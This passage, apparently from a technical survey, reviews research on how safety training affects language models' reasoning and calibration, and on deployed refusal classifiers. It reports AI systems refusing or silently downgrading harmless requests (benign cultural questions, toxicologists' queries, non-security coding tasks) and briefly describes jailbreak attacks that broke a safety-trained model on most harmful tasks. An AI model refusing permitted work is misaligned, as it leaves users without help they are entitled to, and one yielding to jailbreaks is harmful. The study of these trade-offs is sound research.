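DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable and call it the *safety tax*.

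Results from two other 32-billion-parameter models complicate that conclusion. After SafeChain training, LIMO's score on GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of its answers that were harmful rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Because SafeChain's replies came from a related DeepSeek model, Huang and colleagues conjectured that training text does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself.

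### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this conjecture on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. They gave the model each training reply and asked it to rewrite the reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they kept the original. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting set of replies.

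| Training data | Reasoning accuracy, original text | Reasoning accuracy, rewritten text | Safe replies, original text | Safe replies, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal and over half for R1-ACT, but little for STAR-1. Increasing the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's answers to math problems looked less and less like its old ones. Rewriting all 600 examples raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% figures appear to come from the same setup, so results may vary a lot between runs.

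Ten examples raised the share of safe replies from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Most of the thousand examples therefore added little safety, though they may have caused much of the damage.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, had the model write its own refusals from scratch. They told it that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then kept the replies that a safety classifier accepted. The instruction matters because, without it, sampling yields few refusals for the prompts that the model often answers unsafely. A common procedure samples five replies without the instruction and keeps the prompt only if all five pass, so a prompt that the model answers safely half the time is kept 3% of the time. Training on data collected that way didn't make Qwen3-8B safer.

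With the instruction, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful replies on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 35.1% to 9.1%. Across seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, average reasoning accuracy changed by −1.0 to +3.5 points. These models were trained with low-rank updates, which may partly explain these results.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed that complication by training all the weights. It also added a method in which the model learns from text it writes during training. The model answers a harmful prompt as it normally would, and at each token, training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of a frozen copy that has been told to refuse. The table shows the paper's results averaged over five models.

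| | Reasoning and coding accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 68.3% | 54.1% |
| Replies from a larger model | 63.8% | 41.3% |
| The model's own replies, collected beforehand | 64.8% | 17.2% |
| Corrections while the model writes | 67.9% | 12.5% |

Correcting the model as it writes made the models safest and also reduced their accuracy the least. One likely reason is that the frozen copy's predictions differ from the model's mainly in the first ten tokens, where a reply becomes a refusal or an answer, and much less after the first thirty. *EOPSA* (2026) similarly finds that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the training signal, while the rest carry style changes that can harm general ability. But this method also uses the copy's full probabilities instead of single sampled texts, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. The smallest model's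 accuracy on MATH500 still fell from 75.7% to 64.1%.

### Low-rank updates

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) limits how the weights can change. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where α is a fixed scale. At r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row. The update then responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds one direction to its output, whatever the size of W.

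Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA to safety-train three DeepSeek models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DirectRefusal. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but kept their accuracy close to the original, with slight drops on some tests and gains on others. A rank-1 update was enough, while full fine-tuning spread its changes over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions in most layers.

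They explain the difference with a linear model that first learns an old task and then a new one. The new task's inputs contain a little noise in the directions that the old task uses. This noise says nothing about the new labels, so full training eventually erases the weights for those directions, and with them the old task. LoRA can change only r directions, and it uses them for the new task first. If r exceeds what the new task needs by Δ, the error on the old task is at most about

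C · Δ / D

where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, and D measures how many directions the old task is spread over. With D = 100 and three surplus directions, the old task's error is at most about 3% of C. If D is close to 1, a single surplus direction can ruin it.

On this account, LoRA works because refusing takes few directions and reasoning takes many. LoRA should then protect simpler abilities less well, and it failed to give a good trade-off on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model tested on language understanding. But that model was much smaller than the others, which could explain the result instead. The theory also assumes that refusing and reasoning use completely separate directions.

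LoRA can also preserve reasoning by changing the model too little to make it safer. When Xie and colleagues trained a memory-saving version of LoRA on the original DirectRefusal data, reasoning accuracy stayed at 58.0%, but the share of safe replies also stayed at 38.3%. On the rewritten data, the same method reached 98.7% safe replies with no loss in reasoning accuracy, which was 59.2%.

### Updates that leave stored inputs alone

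Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (NSPO), restrict the direction of each update instead of its rank. They run ordinary math, coding and common-sense texts through the model and record the inputs that reach each layer. If these inputs are the columns of a matrix K and the layer's weights are W, the layer's outputs are V = WK. Now suppose that safety training adds Δ to the weights, with ΔK = 0. Then

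(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = V

so every stored input gives exactly the output it gave before. For example, if a layer has three input coordinates and the third is zero in all the stored inputs, training can freely change the weights on the third coordinate. Only inputs where that coordinate isn't zero will notice.

To find the permitted directions, the method computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the stored inputs along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no stored input has a component in that direction. The method takes these zero-eigenvalue directions as the columns of Û and multiplies each safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which removes the gradient's components in all other directions. A small enough step along the projected gradient improves the safety objective, or leaves it unchanged if the projection removes the whole gradient.

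If every layer's update satisfies the constraint, the guarantee holds for the whole network, since each layer passes unchanged outputs to the next. But it covers only the stored inputs and, within a single layer, combinations of them. Niu and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts, and the guarantee doesn't cover problems that use directions absent from those texts. Because real eigenvalues are rarely zero, the researchers treat any up to 0.0005 as zero, which makes ΔK small but not zero. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient separately for each weight, which can push a projected update back into the protected directions.

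Protecting more directions leaves less room for safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of stored texts from 500 to 2,000, general scores improved and safety got worse. Their main results, with 1,000 texts, show almost no loss:

| | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies on HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
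| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4% | 13.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Instruction following (AlpacaEval) | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

The training used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, with the projection in place of a KL penalty. Models trained with neither the projection nor the penalty became safe but lost general ability, while those trained with only the penalty kept their general ability but became much less safe.

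### Checkable rewards and conflicting gradients

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes safety prompts with math and coding problems during reinforcement learning. Software can check a math answer or run a program, but the safety rewards come from another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It scores whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the text is free of harmful content, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether a refusal offers something useful.

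At each step, the method compares the safety gradient g_s with the reasoning gradient g_r. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety would hurt reasoning, so the method removes the part in conflict:

g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

With g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the corrected gradient is (0, 2), the closest gradient to g_s that doesn't oppose g_r. The protection is exact only for infinitely small steps. For larger steps, Sun and colleagues bound the total loss by a sum that grows with the square of each step's size.

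| DeepSeek model | General ability before | General ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7B | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| 14B | 73.4% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.3% |

Training on math and coding may hide some loss in these averages. Even so, the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Leaving out the projection lowered that score by only 1.2 points more and the MATH500 score by 2.5, so the projection explains a modest part of the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered average scores by 0.9 to 3.8 points, far less than fine-tuning on DirectRefusal did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

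### What causes the loss

The constraint itself requires little change. If a model answers a dangerous request harmfully 999 times out of 1,000, conditioning it on not answering harmfully moves it only about 10 bits of KL divergence from the base model. A model that always gives the same 20-token refusal is 66 bits from the base model if each token originally had a 10% chance, and most of that distance comes from the wording of the refusal.

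The experiments also suggest that gains in safety don't require a fixed loss of reasoning ability. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the safest models lost the least. Models also commonly lose reasoning ability without becoming safer. When Niu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with Safe RLHF, which limits average harm, its GSM8K score fell from 75.4% to 51.7% and its harmful replies on HarmBench rose from 7.5% to 41.3%. A small loss may still be unavoidable, but that can't explain losses of 30 points.

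Training on short refusals explains part of the loss. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from refusals the models had written themselves, average accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 44.0% to 42.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model. But Xie and colleagues' model lost 37 points when trained on R1-ACT's replies, which do reason about each request. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on reasoned refusals by a DeepSeek model of similar size, and its accuracy fell by 22.6 points. Text can evidently do damage because it is unlike the model's own writing, even if it is neither short nor written by a much larger model.

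Training on text the model didn't write doesn't always harm its reasoning, though. Lee and colleagues measured each dataset's *perplexity* under Qwen3-1.7B, which is lower for text the model can predict more easily. STAR-1 scored 7.35 and the model's own refusals scored 1.55. Yet average reasoning accuracy, which was 64.9% before training, was 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on the model's own refusals. They used LoRA both times, which may have limited how much STAR-1 changed the model.

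This suggests that drift is the more direct cause and that foreign text is one way to produce it. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that, in both supervised and reinforcement learning, forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the R² of this relationship as 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit.

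The distance that training moves the weights is a poor guide to how much general ability a model loses. Niu and colleagues found that their projected training moved the weights further than ordinary GRPO did, with or without a KL penalty. The model's internal representations of safety prompts also moved further, but those of general prompts moved less than in the run without a penalty. The loss probably depends on whether the changes reach the directions that general tasks use, which would also explain why rank-1 updates do so little harm.

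Fu and colleagues' claim that training on a fixed set of texts is harmful in itself is less certain. In *RL's Razor*, one model learned a task by reinforcement learning, and another was then trained on the first model's text with supervised learning. Both had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. Fixed texts may therefore be harmless if they come from the right distribution.

### Larger models and what the tests miss

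Within one model family and training method, larger models seem to lose less ability. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 models trained on their own collected refusals lost 7.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.6 at 1.7 billion and 0.7 at 8 billion. But size alone doesn't prevent the loss, since the model that lost 31 points had 32 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues trained the largest model tested, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, but they report no other test of its general ability. Outsiders can't run such comparisons on the leading closed models, because they don't have the versions from before safety training.

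Adding alignment data earlier may also have little effect on general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) mixes synthetic examples into the original training text and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

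Some of the apparent gains in reasoning are doubtful. Before safety training, Qwen3-8B scored 85.3% on GSM8K in tests by Lee and colleagues, but 95.5% in tests by Fu and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also found that even DirectRefusal raised the model's average reasoning score, from 76.1% to 78.0%. Safety training may have changed how the model formats or finishes its answers, which a grader could mistake for better reasoning.

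The safety scores also depend on automated judges. Lee and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select the training replies and to grade the trained model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the model trained on R1-ACT gave safe replies 98.4% of the time on three sets of prompts, but a different judge rated 40.0% of its replies to a fourth set harmful.

None of these models follows a hard constraint. Fu and colleagues attacked their safest version of Qwen3-8B with prompts people had written to get around safety training. Only 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt worked for 61.6% of the 159 harmful tasks. The small losses of ability in these studies came from training that made harmful replies rare, and training that made them impossible could cause larger losses.

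Math and coding tests also miss abilities that a model has but stops using. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models about cultural attitudes in 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, and larger models had no clear advantage. Models sometimes refused even though their internal probabilities matched survey respondents' answers. In two families of open models, the gap in refusals grew with each stage of training after the first.

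## Calibration: a theorem and the measurements

Safety training can make a model's confidence less reliable even if its accuracy doesn't change. Calibration has two meanings for language models, and a constraint can worsen it in one sense but not the other.

### Matching text and being right

A model is calibrated to text if it produces statements about as often as people write them. It is calibrated about answers, the sense used so far, if its confidence matches how often it is right.

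Suppose 30% of the football reports in a model's training text mention an injury, and a rule forbids the model to write about injuries. Its reports now differ from the training text by a total variation distance of 0.3. But if the teams it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time, the rule changes neither number. Matching the training text also doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence is accurate. If 80% of the texts on some question repeat a myth, a model that matches them gives the myth a probability of 80%.

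In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) define the first kind of calibration for pieces of information, not words. They group statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group are, on average, as common in real text as in the model's output. Only these averages have to match, so a model can be calibrated without distinguishing the true statements in a group from the false ones.

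### Why matching text produces falsehoods

The theorem relies on a statistical estimate by Good and Turing. If eight of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 8%.

Kalai and Vempala apply this to arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule lets a model work out. Suppose half of such statements in the training text appear only once. About half of the statements in new text will then be ones the model has never seen, so a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about half of its probability. It can't tell which of them are true, and plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, so nearly all of that half is false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. With probability of at least 99% over training sets of n documents,

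hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300 · facts / falsehoods − 7/√n

Here "facts / falsehoods" is the number of true statements of this kind divided by the number of plausible false ones. With a million documents and a million falsehoods per fact, the last two terms add up to less than 0.01. Therefore, if 20% of the facts appear once, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19% of the time.

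The proof assumes that the training text contains only true statements, with at most one per document, and that no unseen statement is far more likely than the average one. It gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent titles of well-known articles, which appear many times in training.

The bound also implies that a model that never hallucinates must be miscalibrated by at least 19%. In the lunch example, if a perfect fact checker removed every falsehood, almost all of the probability would go to statements from the training text, each about twice as likely as before. But half of the statements in new text don't appear in the training text, so the filtered model would differ from real text by about 50%.

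### Errors in general and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and to any set of errors E, with V as the set of valid outputs. They turn the language model into a classifier that calls an output valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test set is half valid text and half random errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

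where δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce outputs above the threshold. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's fit to the text. A model that makes no errors where the classifier often fails must have a large δ.

Hallucination isn't inevitable, though. A system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never gives a false answer. Its output is nothing like ordinary text, but its confidence in its answers can be perfectly calibrated.

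Common tests discourage abstaining. If "I don't know" scores zero, like a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering and should abstain.

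### Adding miscalibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how often facts appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that choose each item based on the one before it, trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

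They then fine-tuned T5-small, an early Google model, on 10,000 invented biographies. Toward the end of training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about them. Miscalibration rose, and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving with ordinary training.

The bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but doesn't guarantee that it will, since a model that repeats a single falsehood is also badly miscalibrated. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

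### From falsehoods to unsafe content

E can be any set, so it could contain unsafe outputs instead of false ones. The bound would then be almost uninformative, because most prompts have far more harmless replies than dangerous ones. That puts |V|/|E| above one and the guaranteed minimum error rate at or below zero. The classifier would probably also make fewer errors, because instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to recognize than a wrong birthday.

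The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, but web text does contain unsafe material. Even without the theorem, a model that never produces unsafe output must differ from that text by at least the unsafe share. The rule is meant to create this difference, but it may also have a side effect on the model's confidence in its answers.

### Confidence before and after alignment training

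The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. Before reinforcement learning, the pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Afterward, they lay much further from it. Developers have largely stopped publishing such plots. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

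Open models allow a direct comparison. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They ran the instruction-tuned versions with both the base model's plain prompt and the chat format, which labels text as user or assistant turns. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE).

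| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Calibration got worse in every model, although average accuracy rose by almost five points.

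*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change on about 22,000 factual questions with free-form answers. Across five pairs of models, ECE rose from 0.017–0.097 to 0.262–0.400. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common, rising from 97 to 1,366 for Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, which accounts for part of the increase in ECE. The exact multiples are unreliable because the base models made so few of these errors. For example, the count for the Qwen3-8B base model is 50 in the main results and 92 in a later test.

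Base models aren't always well calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3 for every base model it tested on math problems, mostly because of overconfidence.

### Constraints, rewards or the chat format

None of these models followed a hard constraint. Exact conditioning can cause overconfidence when it removes possible answers, as in the earlier example with a masked option, but a safety rule would remove almost no answers to ordinary questions like these. The damage to calibration must therefore come from how developers train and prompt the models.

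Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration to preference training. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model trained on those preferences may favor it almost every time. The researchers argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

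The loss function of DPO, which trains on pairs of replies, helps to explain this. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and Δ measures how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. If the data recorded a 70–30 split in votes for a pair, the best value of βΔ would be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With only one vote per pair, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

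Huang and colleagues tested this by running DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes through the data. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Capping βΔ, with a lower cap where the model started out less certain, kept accuracy at 47.6% and cut near-certain errors by up to 35%. ECE still rose, but only to 0.363. With Qwen3-8B, the gap did not grow uncontrollably even without the cap, and adding the cap made almost no difference.

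Preference rewards can't be the only cause of overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds it after instruction tuning alone, whichever dataset the developers used. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that reinforcement learning on math problems, where software checks the answers, also makes overconfidence worse.

A reward for saying false things can also have little effect. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for sounding certain. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterward. A control model trained on correct trivia answers scored 0.099. Differences this small could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so they don't establish the collapse in the paper's title. The training may have been too weak,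 since the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training.

The evidence on the chat format is mixed. In the MMLU table, it adds only 0.027 to the average ECE, compared with 0.131 for tuning. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the weights matter more, but their own counts of near-certain errors suggest otherwise:

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
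|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |

By these counts, the format accounts for about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The difference from MMLU may come from the measure of confidence, which averages over all the words of an answer. If the chat format produces longer answers with more predictable words, it raises that average without raising the model's confidence in the fact.

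### Repairs

The simplest fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a model's scores by one constant before the softmax. This makes the model less confident without changing its top answer. Xiao and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers.

| Model | ECE after preference training | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
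|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Fine-tuning had the lowest error for all four models on questions like those used in training. On a separate science test, each method was better for two of the four models. Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were badly calibrated, so the first column doesn't show typical damage. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was already decent.

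*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also finds that supervised training can restore calibration. It compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data. Supervised training repaired the model's confidence, while reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error only by raising accuracy, and DPO made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But supervised training doesn't always help. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) finds that its effect varies widely with the model, the dataset and the way of measuring confidence, and can change considerably from one pass through the data to the next.

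Another repair changes only the prompt, by moving the answer into the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the user supplies it, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how they asked. Moving the answer lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. However, they asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would also lower ECE.

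### Confidence in refusals

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) asked models to answer questions from passages deliberately made ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Where the flaw was serious, the model had to refuse and name the right reason. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.226 to 0.519 when models refused and from 0.406 to 0.580 when they answered. Refusals were better calibrated than answers, but both were poorly calibrated. Models expressed maximum confidence in more than 73% of replies, although only 40% to 69% were right. These refusals concern missing or faulty information, so they are weak evidence about refusals of harmful requests.

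In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), models predicted whether they would refuse requests, including harmful ones, and rated their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.017, and GPT-5.2 had 0.095. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its wrong predictions at the highest confidence level. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied 60 times, but predicted compliance and then refused only three times. It was wrong more often about "likely harmful" requests (20.7%) than about borderline ones (9.0%). A model that predicts its own refusals perfectly could still refuse the wrong requests.

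To refuse the right requests, a model needs a good estimate of how likely each one is to be harmful. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes refusals of harmless requests as a sign that this estimate is too high. A low threshold for refusing can also cause them. If a model refuses whenever the chance of harm exceeds 5%, then among requests with a 10% chance, nine out of ten refusals are unnecessary even if every estimate is correct.

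No published study appears to isolate the effect of safety training on calibration. *The Alignment Veto* comes closest. In its tests on cultural attitudes, the average accuracy score for the sensitive questions that models answered rose from 0.476 for base models to 0.658 for fully tuned ones, even as refusals increased. It didn't measure whether the models' confidence matched that accuracy. The experiments that fine-tuned reasoning models on a thousand refusals could show this effect if researchers also compared the models' confidence on ordinary questions before and after fine-tuning.

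## Refusals and filters in deployed systems

In commercial products, the hard constraint is usually a classifier that scores how dangerous a request or draft reply is. The software blocks or replaces anything that scores above a threshold, so the probability of the blocked replies typically goes to a single refusal message. Most mistakes affect harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a medical student's question about how nerve agents affect the body.

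### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has built two generations of classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation added 23.7% to the computation and led to a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. The second generation adds about 1% to the computation and refuses 0.05% of queries.

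*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a newer system that checks conversations in up to two stages. A *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes, scores every exchange while Claude writes. If the score is too high, a second classifier, fine-tuned from a small Claude model, scores both sides of the conversation. The software then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

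The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage cleared more than 99% of those exchanges, so the system flagged 0.05% of traffic overall. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. A second stage helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. On a set of attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other.

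One false alarm cuts off the rest of a reply. To make these cutoffs rarer, the system averages the probe's score over recent tokens, and the probe's training heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless text.

The table compares four versions of the system.

| System | Computation relative to previous generation | Share of queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
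| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct if the starting point is 0.38%. From the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%, and the final system refuses more often than the two intermediate versions. The 0.05% includes any flagged queries that really were dangerous. It comes from a month-long *shadow deployment*, in which software scores live traffic without acting on it, so it doesn't measure how users respond to being refused.

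### Why most alarms can be false

Before comparing several of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The effect of this seemingly low rate depends on how rare harmful requests are.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks every harmful request but also 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks the harmful one and about ten harmless ones, so only about 9% of blocked requests are harmful. Halving the false alarm rate would still leave about five harmless requests blocked for each harmful one. The rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the blocked requests to be harmful.

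False alarms aren't spread evenly across users. Ten of them may be acceptable if that stops one person from building a weapon, especially if the average user gets only one in 1,000 requests. But if 1% of harmless requests concern toxic chemicals and all the false alarms fall on those, a toxicologist asking about such chemicals is blocked one time in ten. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this unevenness. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

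### Replacing an answer with a weaker model's

A system can pass a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a system that sends queries on some topics to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose reply replaces the one Fable 5 would have given. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

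That per-session figure isn't comparable with the weapons classifiers' per-query figure of 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 5% of 50-query sessions would trigger one.

Users may also find a weaker answer harder to recognize than a refusal. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm found that the model's weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

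Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards lifted, so comparing the two is the closest these products come to a controlled experiment. Citing Anthropic's own results, paddo reports that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

The two products behave identically unless a safeguard triggers, so by the earlier bound on averages, a real difference of 5.1 points requires a trigger in at least 5.1% of attempts. If a trigger lowered the chance of success by 20 points, safeguards must have triggered in about a quarter of attempts. Long tasks are especially vulnerable to false alarms, because a false alarm at any step can affect everything after it.

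In the system card, the report it published with Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable at cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. More capable models may therefore come with more false alarms, even if classifiers improve.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the two versions and lets organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for access to Mythos. Base rates help explain why this makes sense. If only one in a million requests from verified organizations were harmful, a filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate would block about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

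### Over-refusal by the model itself

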